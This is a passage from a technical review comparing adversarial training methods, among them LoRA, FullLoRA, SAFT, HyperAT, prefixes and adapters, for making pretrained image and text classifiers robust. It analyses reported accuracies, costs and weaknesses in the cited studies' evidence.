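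Their own method, TWINS, preserves only the statistics in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and standard deviation. It trains two copies of the network on adversarial examples, and the copies share all their other weights. One copy normalises with the statistics from robust pretraining and the other with those of the current batch. The user deploys only the second copy. Average accuracy under AutoAttack over five datasets rose from 30.2% to 31.4%, though accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200.

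Preserving robustness from pretraining is only one reason TWINS helps. On some datasets, it still beat ordinary adversarial training when Liu and colleagues replaced the pretrained statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights also moved away from their pretrained values faster with TWINS than without it, so a robust model doesn't have to stay close to its starting weights.

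Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found that the gradients from clean and adversarial examples point in very different directions, so training the backbone on both can move its weights back and forth. Their method, *AutoLoRa*, uses LoRA to keep the clean loss from updating the backbone. Clean images go through the backbone plus a LoRA branch, and their loss updates only the branch and the output layer. Adversarial examples go through the backbone alone and update all its weights. Another loss term pulls the backbone's predictions on adversarial examples towards the branch's predictions on the clean originals. The user discards the branch after training.

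AutoLoRa is therefore a form of full fine-tuning, and its results don't show that an ordinary LoRA model is robust. On a ResNet-50, it averaged 39.3% under PGD and 69.6% on clean images over the five datasets, according to figures quoted by Hua and colleagues. The fairest comparison is with the version of TWINS that also penalises differences between predictions on clean and altered images. That version averaged 36.8% and 69.2%, so AutoLoRa's accuracy under PGD was about 2.5 points higher, with nearly the same clean accuracy. RoLI's higher scores don't show which remedy is best, because they came from Swin-B, a newer and larger network that averaged 40.0% under PGD with full fine-tuning and no remedy.

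### Forgetting in text models

The usual backbones for text, BERT and RoBERTa, had no adversarial pretraining, so any robustness they bring comes from what they learned about language in general. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial training makes these models forget much of that knowledge. As they trained BERT adversarially on IMDB reviews, its weights moved steadily further from their pretrained values. The final distance was larger when the training objective emphasized robustness more and clean accuracy less.

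Distance between weights is weak evidence of forgetting, as TWINS shows, but Dong and colleagues also tested a remedy based on features. Let $S$ be the features of the model being tuned, $T$ those of the original model and $Y$ the correct label. Their method, RIFT, trains the model so that $S$ predicts both $Y$ and $T$, using the identity

$$I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Ordinary classification training takes care of the first term. For the second, RIFT takes a batch of texts with the same label and computes the tuned model's features $\hat{s}_i$ for an attacked version of each text. It then trains the model to pick out the original model's features $t_i$ for the same text, by raising

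$$\frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_j)}},$$

where $f$ is a learned measure of similarity. Comparing only texts with the same label avoids pushing apart texts that the classifier should group together. When Dong and colleagues dropped this restriction, robust accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

The attacks targeted 1,000 test items from IMDB and from SNLI, whose task is to judge how one sentence relates to another. The table gives accuracy under the Genetic attack, which repeatedly recombines word swaps and keeps the most damaging versions. Mixout resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values at each training step.

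| Training | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 74.8 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 82.6 |
| With a penalty on weight changes | 73.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| With Mixout | 75.4 | 70.6 | 76.3 | 82.6 |
| With RIFT | 77.2 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 83.5 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, and RIFT adds 0.9 to 3.2 points across both datasets, both models and two attacks. With 1,000 items, the standard error of a difference is up to 2 points if the models' mistakes are independent, so no single result is strong evidence. But RIFT beat plain adversarial training in all eight comparisons. The penalty on weight changes made the models slightly less robust to the Genetic attack, which suggests that preserving weights is a poor substitute for preserving features.

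Too much preservation also lowers robustness. On IMDB with BERT, accuracy under the Genetic attack rose from 74.8% to 77.2% as Dong and colleagues increased the weight on the second term from 0 to 0.1, then fell to 76.2% at 0.3. These results give a reason to expect that small updates might help adversarial training in text, but they don't test LoRA or adapters, because all the weights were trainable in every model.

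## Can adversarial training work when only a few weights are updated?

Adversarial training can make a standard image classifier robust while more than 90% of its weights stay frozen, though adversarially training the whole network usually works slightly better. On CIFAR-10, LoRA scored 1.3 to 3.1 points lower than full fine-tuning under AutoAttack at 8/255 in three studies. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) describes SAFT, which trains about 4% of the existing weights. SAFT matched full fine-tuning on one network and scored 2 to 3 points lower on two others.

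These methods save memory and storage but much less time, because training still requires generating an attack on every image. The models in these comparisons started from standard backbones, so all their robustness had to come from tuning. Hua and colleagues found that starting from a robust backbone narrows the differences between methods.

### What training fewer weights saves

For each trained weight, a program stores the weight itself, its gradient and whatever the optimiser remembers between steps. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum remembers one number per weight and Adam, another common optimiser, remembers two. If a network has $N$ weights of four bytes each and the optimiser remembers $k$ numbers per weight, full fine-tuning needs

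$$4N(2 + k) \text{ bytes}.$$

Training only a fraction $\rho$ of the weights saves at least $4kN(1-\rho)$ bytes of optimiser memory. For ViT-Base with Adam, Wang and colleagues calculate a saving of 0.61 GiB out of 1.27 GiB. For ViT-Huge, which has 632 million weights, the saving is 4.54 GiB. But memory must also hold the network's intermediate results for every image in the batch, and for small networks these take up most of it.

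Freezing weights saves little computation in adversarial training, because generating the attack takes most of it. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of computation, backpropagating to the pixels takes another, and computing gradients for the weights takes a third. An ordinary training step then takes 3 units, and freezing nearly all the weights cuts that to about 2. In adversarial training with ten PGD steps, the attack alone takes 20 units, whichever weights the user trains. The total is 23 units for full fine-tuning and about 22 with a frozen backbone, a saving of 4%, compared with 33% in ordinary training.

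A user short of computing time may do better to train for fewer epochs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 backbones under three training plans: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of linear probing. Linear probing trains the fewest weights but still attacks each image in every one of its 50 epochs. Full fine-tuning was the best method overall, and robust backbones performed clearly best when resources were short.

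Wang and colleagues measured these costs for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, extrapolating the total time from the time per step.

| Method | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per step | Hours for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.551 | 1.118 | 4.86 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.129 | 1.629 | 7.08 |
| SAFT | 5.582 | 1.114 | 4.84 |

SAFT took the same time as full fine-tuning and used 15% less peak memory. The measured saving was 0.97 GiB, which is more than the formula explains. With SGD and momentum, SAFT should save about 0.3 GiB of optimiser memory and at most another 0.3 GiB of stored gradients.

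LoRA was 46% slower than full fine-tuning in this test, whereas *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that it took 27% less time, at 8.10 hours against 11.17. LoRA adds two small multiplications to every matrix it modifies, and the program repeats them at each attack step. They involve little arithmetic, but many small operations can still slow down a graphics processor, especially on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The 27% saving is also larger than expected, possibly because Yuan and colleagues' program also computed weight gradients during the attack, where they aren't used. Full fine-tuning would then require 33 units and LoRA 22. Either way, LoRA's speed depends heavily on the implementation.

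The storage saving is more reliable. A rank-32 LoRA update for ViT-Base has 4.7 million weights, compared with 85.2 million for a full copy of the network, so a user with many tasks needs about one-eighteenth as much space per task.

### LoRA and FullLoRA

With plain LoRA, PGD attacks the model with the combined weights $W_0 + BA$, and training updates only $B$ and $A$. Yuan and colleagues applied rank-32 updates to three attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each layer of ViT-Base. They trained for 40 epochs on images attacked with ten PGD steps at 8/255.

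Their own method, FullLoRA, makes two changes. It adds LoRA updates to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, and to the output layer. It also normalises the input to each update:

$$h = W_0x + BA\left(\alpha \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right).$$

Here, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the features in $x$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. Yuan and colleagues added this step because, when they compared a standard model with an adversarially trained one, the scales and biases in the normalisation layers differed especially clearly.

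The trained scale $\alpha$ adds little flexibility. Multiplying the normalised input by $\alpha$ and then by $A$ is the same as multiplying it by $A$ with each column scaled by the matching entry of $\alpha$, and training $A$ alone could have produced that matrix. The scale may still make training easier. The new elements are the constant term $BA\beta$ and the division by $\sigma(x)$. Because of the division, the update can't be merged into $W_0$ after training, so the extra parts remain in the deployed network.

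On CIFAR-10, plain LoRA scored 45.13% under AutoAttack. Adding updates to the first and output layers raised this to 46.26%, and adding normalisation raised it to 46.94%, a smaller gain. Clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.6% and then to 87.1%. Training only the existing normalisation layers gave 20.97% under AutoAttack, so adjusting their scales and biases is not enough.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ViT-Base at 8/255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and Imagenette has ten easy ones.

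| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26 | 45.13 | 46.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49 | 22.53 | 25.80 |
| TinyImageNet | 22.07 | 18.42 | 20.80 |
| Imagenette | 67.60 | 60.00 | 64.02 |
| ImageNet | 47.39 | 42.32 | 45.17 |

FullLoRA recovers roughly half to two-thirds of the robustness that plain LoRA loses. Except on ImageNet, its scores are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.13 points on these datasets. The other scores come with no standard deviations. Imagenette's test set had only 500 images, so the 4-point gain there has a standard error of about 3 points.

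Yuan and colleagues also plotted how far each tuned model's weights were from those of the fully fine-tuned model, and found that FullLoRA's were closer than LoRA's. To make the plot, they merged each update's normalisation into the network's existing normalisation layers. Those layers also feed the frozen matrices, so the merged network computes a different function from the FullLoRA model, which makes the plot weak evidence about why FullLoRA works.

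### Training the weights with the largest gradients

SAFT adds nothing to the network. It chooses some of the existing weights and trains only those. To choose them, Wang and colleagues run one epoch of adversarial training and give each weight $\theta_i$ the score

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(x + \delta, y)\right|\,\right],$$

the average size of its gradient on attacked images. Suppose a weight has gradients of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2 on three images. Its score is 0.3, although the gradients nearly cancel out. SAFT keeps the top 5% of scores and freezes the other weights for the rest of training. With a mask $m$ of ones for the chosen weights and zeros for the others, each update is

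$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The program still computes gradients for the frozen weights before the mask removes them, which is why SAFT is no faster than full fine-tuning. The scoring epoch adds about seven minutes to the time in the cost table. It also needs a running score for every weight, which takes as much memory as momentum for the whole network.

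The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. ViT-Small is a narrower version of ViT-Base. Every model scored 0.00% before adversarial training.

| Backbone and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | FullLoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 41.16 | 38.63 | 39.07 | 41.61 |
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 40.53 | 34.97 | 35.36 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.92 | 29.85 | 29.84 | 33.20 |
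| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 22.58 | 19.76 | 19.80 | 21.80 |
| ViT-Base, TinyImageNet | 14.92 | 4.89 | 5.73 | 14.34 |

SAFT beats LoRA in every row, but its results against full fine-tuning are less consistent. Its 0.45-point lead on ViT-Base could be chance, since with 10,000 test images the difference between two scores near 41% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They describe SAFT's remaining gap on ViT-Small and Swin-B as about 1% across attacks, but under AutoAttack it is 2.1 and 2.7 points, respectively. SAFT also has lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning, by 2.5 points on ViT-Base and almost 5 points on the other two networks.

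The result also depends on the training loss. With TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images, SAFT scored 41.04% on ViT-Base and full fine-tuning scored 41.38%. With MART, which gives more weight to images the model gets wrong, full fine-tuning reached 44.73%, its best score in the study, while SAFT scored 40.50%.

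Training fewer weights may improve robustness on new images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, accuracy under PGD attack was 25.05% for full fine-tuning, 27.10% for LoRA and 28.20% for SAFT. The order was the same on two other shifted versions of CIFAR-10, although full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 percentage points on the original test images. The fully fine-tuned model may have overfitted to the attacked training images.

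### Three versions of the same comparison

*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and FullLoRA for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10. All three methods used 40 epochs of training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
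|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 41.16 | 48.26 | 48.55 |
| LoRA | 38.63 | 45.13 | 47.25 |
| FullLoRA | 39.07 | 46.97 | 47.14 |
| FullLoRA's gain over LoRA | 0.44 | 1.84 | −0.11 |
| Learning rate for full fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate for LoRA | 0.04 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Weights trained by LoRA (millions) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning in every study. FullLoRA clearly outperforms LoRA only in the study that introduced it, which was also the only one to use a much higher learning rate for both methods. Wang and colleagues found FullLoRA slightly worse than LoRA with TRADES and MART.

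The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Lv and colleagues' study may be small because LoRA trained more weights than the reported rank implies. They report a rank of 16, which would give about 2.4 million trainable weights in the usual five matrices per layer. But they count 9.4 million, which is close to the number expected at rank 64.

In the table, SAFT's 41.61% is lower than every score from the other two studies, including those for plain LoRA. SAFT matched full fine-tuning, but in a training setup where full fine-tuning scored 7 points lower than it did elsewhere. The lower learning rate may be one reason for that gap, as may differences in the pretrained networks or the handling of images. It is unknown whether SAFT would match a stronger full fine-tuning baseline.

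### Do other choices of weights work as well?

Wang and colleagues trained separate ViT-Base models on CIFAR-10 with different ways of choosing 5% of the weights.

| Weights trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained values | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55 | 44.41 |

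The differences are far too large to be sampling error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chosen weights are specific to robustness. They also found that the choice hardly depends on the attack. Scoring the weights with four different attacks produced sets that overlapped by 83% to 92%, but the set chosen with clean images shared only 31% of its weights with the set chosen with attacked images.

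However, using the same learning rate for every choice favours SAFT. For a small step, the masked update lowers the loss by approximately

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta - \eta\, m \odot g) \approx \eta \sum_i m_i g_i^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Choosing the weights with the largest gradients therefore comes close to choosing those that reduce the loss fastest at a fixed learning rate. On CIFAR-10, SAFT's 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training. A random 5% would account for about 5%, so a step at the same learning rate would move the weights less than a tenth as far in total. A higher learning rate could make up some of the difference.

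The low clean accuracies are another sign of undertraining. Training the randomly chosen weights gave 52% accuracy on a task where LoRA reached 80% and the standard model 96%. The experiment shows that SAFT's choice of weights works much better at a learning rate of 0.04. Tuning the learning rate separately for each choice would show how much of the advantage comes from the weights themselves.

Wang and colleagues also set weights to zero in a fully fine-tuned robust model. Zeroing the 5% with the largest gradients cut accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. But zeroing the large-gradient weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so it damaged the whole classifier. Setting a weight to zero erases its pretrained value as well as the change made by adversarial training. Resetting the weights to their pretrained values would test their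 role in robustness more directly.

### Are robust updates sparse rather than low-rank?

Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA does worse because robustness needs changes to a small number of weights, and those changes don't form a low-rank matrix. An update can change few weights and still have high rank. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the 768 diagonal entries of a 768 × 768 matrix changes only 0.13% of the entries, which is within a 5% limit, but the update has rank 768, so LoRA at rank 32 can't reproduce it. Adding 0.1 to every entry is a rank-1 update that LoRA can reproduce, but SAFT can't because all 589,824 entries change.

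The strongest result for the sparse view is on TinyImageNet, where LoRA reached 4.89% robust accuracy and SAFT 14.34%. Wang and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to the dataset being further from the pretraining data. That explanation is doubtful, since TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs and the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet. LoRA also had slightly higher clean accuracy than SAFT, 55.5% against 54.4%, so it had learned the task without becoming robust.

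Low rank doesn't always cause this failure. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, LoRA at the same rank scored 18.42% on TinyImageNet, which was 83% of the score for full fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it reached only 33% of the full fine-tuning score. The two studies used different image sizes and learning rates. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 for LoRA, while Wang and colleagues state a single rate of 0.04.

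LoRA can need a much higher learning rate because of the way it starts. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix, one SGD step of full fine-tuning changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so its first step sets $B$ to $-\eta G A^\top$ and changes the matrix by

$$BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

A common way to initialise $A$ gives its entries a mean of zero and a variance of $1/(3k)$, where $k$ is the number of columns. The product $A^\top A$ then averages $r/(3k)$ times the identity matrix, where $r$ is the rank. For $r = 32$ and $k = 768$, this factor is 1/72, so without an extra scaling factor, LoRA's first step in the direction of the gradient is about 1/72 as large as that of full fine-tuning. The ratio changes as $B$ grows, but the small first step may explain why a learning rate 50 times higher could be sensible.

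The learning rate can't fully explain how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Lv and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for both methods, and LoRA came within 1.3 points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, yet on Caltech-256 LoRA gained almost no robustness when it started from a standard Swin-B, though it slightly beat full fine-tuning when it started from a robust one. LoRA may therefore have more trouble when a small update must build robustness from scratch using few images.

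Raising the rank helps somewhat. When Yuan and colleagues raised FullLoRA's rank from 8 to 64, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.10% to 47.12%, still about a point below full fine-tuning. Most of the gain came by rank 32. SAFT's accuracy also changed little with the share of weights trained, rising from 40.82% at 1% to 41.68% at 7%.

Wang and colleagues also tested DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately and limits only the directional update to a low rank. At rank 32 it scored 40.29%, closing more than half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT. They take the remaining gap as evidence that low rank is the limitation. But DoRA changes both how training proceeds and which updates are possible, since rescaling the pretrained vectors can produce a full-rank change, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

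The LoRA and SAFT models also seem to differ in which matrices could be updated. LoRA's 4.7 million weights are consistent with updates to five matrices per layer, while SAFT could choose weights from six, including an attention matrix that LoRA apparently left frozen. The six matrices hold 84.9 million weights across the layers of ViT-Base, so 5% should be 4.2 million, but the study reports 3.1 million for SAFT without explaining the difference.

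The set of important weights also changes during training. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores during SAFT training, 96% of the original choices were still in the top 5% after one epoch, but only 56% were after ten. The overlap then stayed roughly level, ending at 58%. This is far more than the 5% expected by chance, but many of the weights with the largest gradients late in training were ones SAFT had frozen.

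A direct test would examine the difference $D = W_{\text{adv}} - W_0$ between a matrix after full adversarial training and the same matrix before it. The best rank-32 approximation captures a share of the squared entries of $D$ equal to

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{32} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $D$ in descending order. The best sparse approximation keeps the largest entries of $D$, and a researcher could compare the shares the two capture with equal numbers of trained weights. Wang and colleagues measured the concentration of gradients instead, which does not show that the final change is sparse or that it has high rank. On the current evidence, SAFT is a promising alternative to LoRA, but the reason for its advantage is still open.

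### Full adversarial training can also fail

Full fine-tuning is an unreliable benchmark on some tasks. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adversarially trained all the weights of six standard backbones. On photographs of similar aircraft types, a ViT trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 ended with 3.0% clean accuracy and 2.0% robust accuracy. When the attacks were strong from the start, the models were slow to begin learning the new classes. At 4/255, they started around epoch 10 on Caltech-256 and after epoch 30 on the aircraft.

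Their remedy is to start training on clean images and then raise the attack budget steadily to its target. This brought the aircraft model to 57.0% clean and 6.7% robust accuracy. On a car dataset, Swin's clean accuracy rose from 13.2% to 78.0% and its robust accuracy from 5.6% to 23.5%. The schedule doesn't always improve robustness at the full budget. On Stanford Dogs, Swin gained 14 points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell from 11.1% to 8.7%.

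Ngnawé and colleagues did not test parameter-efficient methods. LoRA's failure on TinyImageNet looks different because the model had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness, and it is unclear whether a schedule would fix that. On harder tasks, though, when a method matches full fine-tuning at a constant budget, the fully fine-tuned model may never have properly learned the task.

### Combining several kinds of adversarial training

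Lv and colleagues' own method, Hyper Adversarial Tuning (HyperAT), trains one LoRA update for each of several adversarial losses. A single hypernetwork, a small network that outputs the weights of another network, generates all of these updates. It takes vectors that identify the loss, the layer and the weight matrix, and produces the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. Each training step picks one loss at random, attacks the images and updates the hypernetwork. After training, the method averages the LoRA updates for the different losses into one.

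HyperAT, trained with four losses, reached 50.29% accuracy under AutoAttack with ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.15% to 49.21% for full fine-tuning with each loss alone. It trained 18.3 million weights, about a fifth as many as full fine-tuning. On ViT-Large, full fine-tuning with the best single loss did slightly better, at 51.13% against HyperAT's 50.87%.

HyperAT combined four losses, while each fully fine-tuned model in the comparison used one, so these results don't show that LoRA makes a model more robust than full fine-tuning. With only two losses, HyperAT scored 48.21%, slightly below ordinary full adversarial training. A fairer test would also train the whole network on all four losses.

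Lv and colleagues also tried AutoLoRa, which Xu and colleagues designed for tuning all the weights of a robust backbone. On a standard ViT-Base, it scored 46.44% under AutoAttack, which was lower than plain LoRA, and its clean accuracy was 7 points below LoRA's.

*LoFT* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to move adversarial training from pretraining to tuning. It pretrained its backbones on ordinary, unlabeled images, then updated 1% to 5% as many weights as the backbone has. Pretraining and tuning together took 9.44 hours, a third of the previous best method's time. Compared with methods that pretrain adversarially, *LoFT* raised CIFAR-10 robustness from 45.04% to 58.44% and clean accuracy from 77.41% to 83.38%. This comparison supports adversarial training during tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating fewer weights.

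### Separate weights for clean and attacked images

A very small set of weights can switch a network between accurate and robust behaviour if the rest of the network has learned to support both. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, gave clean and attacked images their own small sets of weights, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$, and shared all the other weights $\psi$. Training minimised

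$$a\,L(f(x; \psi, \phi_{\text{clean}}), y) + (1-a)\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta; \psi, \phi_{\text{adv}}), y),$$

where $a$ sets the balance between the two kinds of image. The separate weights could be as small as one classification token, an extra vector of 768 numbers that the Transformer processes alongside the image patches.

The table gives results for ViT-Base on ImageNet with $a = 0.5$. The attack was 40 steps of PGD at 4/255.

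| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64 | 0.00 |
| Attacked images only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, with all weights shared | 82.37 | 0.00 |
| Both, tested with the clean token | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both, tested with the adversarial token | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Replacing 768 of the network's 86 million weights raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 50%. Larger sets of separate weights did about as well, with 50.02% for separate normalisation scales and biases and 50.69% for a separate first layer. Without any separate weights, the network learned to classify clean images but had no robustness.

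Rebuffi and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch rather than tuning a frozen standard backbone, so the shared weights had also learned from attacked images. When Yuan and colleagues trained 40,000 normalisation weights on a frozen standard backbone, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 36%. The number of weights needed for robustness therefore depends on what the frozen part can already do.

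The two tokens also leave the user with a choice at test time, because an attacked image doesn't come with a label. Rebuffi and colleagues avoid this by mixing the tokens:

$$\phi = b\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-b)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

Moving $b$ from 1 to 0 gradually trades clean accuracy for robustness without further training. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks, one standard and one robust, doesn't work because both clean and robust accuracy fall as soon as the weights are mixed.

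## Can language models be made robust by training only adapters or prefixes?

Adversarial training makes a text classifier harder to fool even when it updates only a prefix, but it seems to work much better when it updates the whole model. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) used the same adversarial training on both and measured accuracy under word swaps of 30.5% for the prefix and 48.4% for the full model. Other researchers report larger gains from defences designed for prefixes and adapters, but they either did not try the same defence on a fully fine-tuned model or did not report that model's accuracy.

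### Altered embeddings and altered words

Adversarial training for text often alters embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts words or pieces of words, because unlike words, they can change gradually, as pixels can. Yang and Liu altered the embeddings with ten steps of PGD, limiting the length of the change, and trained only a prefix with ten positions. The frozen backbone was GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters.

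The alternative is to attack the training texts themselves and add the altered versions to the training data. This is slower because the attack has to search through possible words or spellings. Yang and Liu tried it with three attacks. PWWS swaps in synonyms, VIPER replaces characters with lookalikes, and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 film reviews after 100 epochs of prefix tuning.

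| Training texts | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 |
| With altered embeddings | 93.7 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 33.1 |
| With synonym swaps | 91.2 | 56.6 | 23.0 | 38.6 |
| With lookalike characters | 93.6 | 25.5 | 52.2 | 36.2 |
| With paraphrases | 89.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 | 59.9 |

Training on text altered by one attack protects best against that same attack. Training on altered embeddings helps a little against all three attacks, but much less than training on the attack being defended against. Long training on a single attack can weaken protection against others. The prefix trained on synonym swaps scored 42.1% under VIPER after 20 epochs and 23.0% after 100.

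Ordinary prefix tuning on SST-2 took about 6 hours on one GPU, compared with 30 hours for training on altered embeddings and 79 to 476 hours for training on altered texts. On two larger datasets, AG News and SNLI, altering the embeddings made prefix tuning 11 to 12 times slower. Ten attack steps on a frozen backbone slow training by about this much, as they do with images.

### The same training for the whole model

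Yang and Liu also trained every weight of GPT-2 medium on altered embeddings, though only on SST-2. The next table includes two more attacks. TextBugger replaces and misspells words, and a universal trigger is a short string of words that the attacker places in front of every input.

| Method | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9 | 93.7 | 24.8 | 4.6 | 30.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
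| Prefix tuning | 100 | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 3 | 93.6 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Adversarial prefix tuning | 20 | 89.5 | 32.0 | 17.4 | 43.3 | 27.4 | 8.6 |
| Adversarial prefix tuning | 100 | 93.7 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 27.5 | 9.0 |

Adversarial full fine-tuning beats both versions of adversarial prefix tuning under all five attacks. The gap under PWWS is 18 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,821 test reviews, so sampling error can't explain it. The prefix's advantage is that it needs only 2 megabytes of storage per task, compared with 725 for the full model. The comparison covers one dataset and one backbone, so the gap could be smaller on others.

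A prefix may also be harder to train. Yang and Liu tried training one with a loss that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and altered embeddings. Validation accuracy stayed at 0% for the first 15 epochs with one setting and for all 20 epochs with the other. Accuracy can be zero on this two-class task because GPT-2 answers with a word, which may not be either label. Yang and Liu suggest that the prefix has too few weights, but they did not try this loss with full fine-tuning, so the loss or its settings could equally be the cause.

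### Adjusting a second prefix at test time

Yang and Liu's own defence avoids adversarial training. It keeps the trained prefix fixed and fits a second one to each batch of test inputs, in three steps:

1. Run the tuned model on the training set and keep the texts it classifies correctly. For each of these, record the activations (the numbers a layer computes) at the position where the model gives its answer.
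2. For each layer $j$, use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these activations vary most. The matrix $Q^{(j)}$ projects onto those directions.
3. At test time, add a new prefix to the trained one and adjust it for 5 or 10 gradient steps to reduce

$$\sum_{j} \left\| H_T^{(j)} \left(I - Q^{(j)}\right) \right\|_2,$$

where $H_T^{(j)}$ holds the activations for the test batch. The sum covers the three lowest layers and measures how far the activations lie from the usual directions.

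Suppose the activations of correctly classified reviews vary only along the first of two axes. An attacked review with activations (3, 1) is then at a distance of 1 from that axis, and the new prefix might move it to (3, 0.2). This adjustment needs no label, but it also can't determine whether the first number should have been 3 or −3, so the activations can become normal while the classification stays wrong.

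The table compares accuracy before and after adding the second prefix to an ordinary trained one. "Guessing" is the accuracy of random answers.

| Dataset | Guessing | PWWS, before | PWWS, after | VIPER, before | VIPER, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 16.6 | 50.4 | 1.9 | 44.7 | 5.1 | 85.7 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 52.2 | 76.5 |
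| SNLI | 33.3 | 25.5 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 71.0 |

The results against triggers are impressive, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Under the PWWS and VIPER attacks, though, most of the improved scores are close to chance. On SST-2 and SNLI, the second prefix may mostly be replacing wrong answers with random ones.

The attack probably did not adapt to the defence. Classifying the whole SST-2 test set with the second prefix took about a minute, which suggests that Yang and Liu ran it once on texts that had already been attacked. PWWS queries the model many times for each text, and it could succeed more often if those queries went to the model with the second prefix in place. For the same reason, the 57.6% that adversarial prefix tuning reached under PWWS with a second prefix is not clearly better than the 48.4% for adversarial full fine-tuning. Yang and Liu did not add a second prefix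 to the fully fine-tuned model, although the method would allow it.

Two choices in the set-up also help the defence. Every text in a batch came from the same attack, and Yang and Liu appear to have chosen the learning rate separately for each attack. Processing one text at a time lowered accuracy on SST-2 under triggers from 85.7% to 73.1%, but made little difference under the other attacks. On an even mix of clean and TextBugger inputs, with an adversarially trained prefix, the second prefix raised accuracy from 60.7% to 69.7% with a single learning rate, and would have raised it to 74.7% with separately chosen settings.

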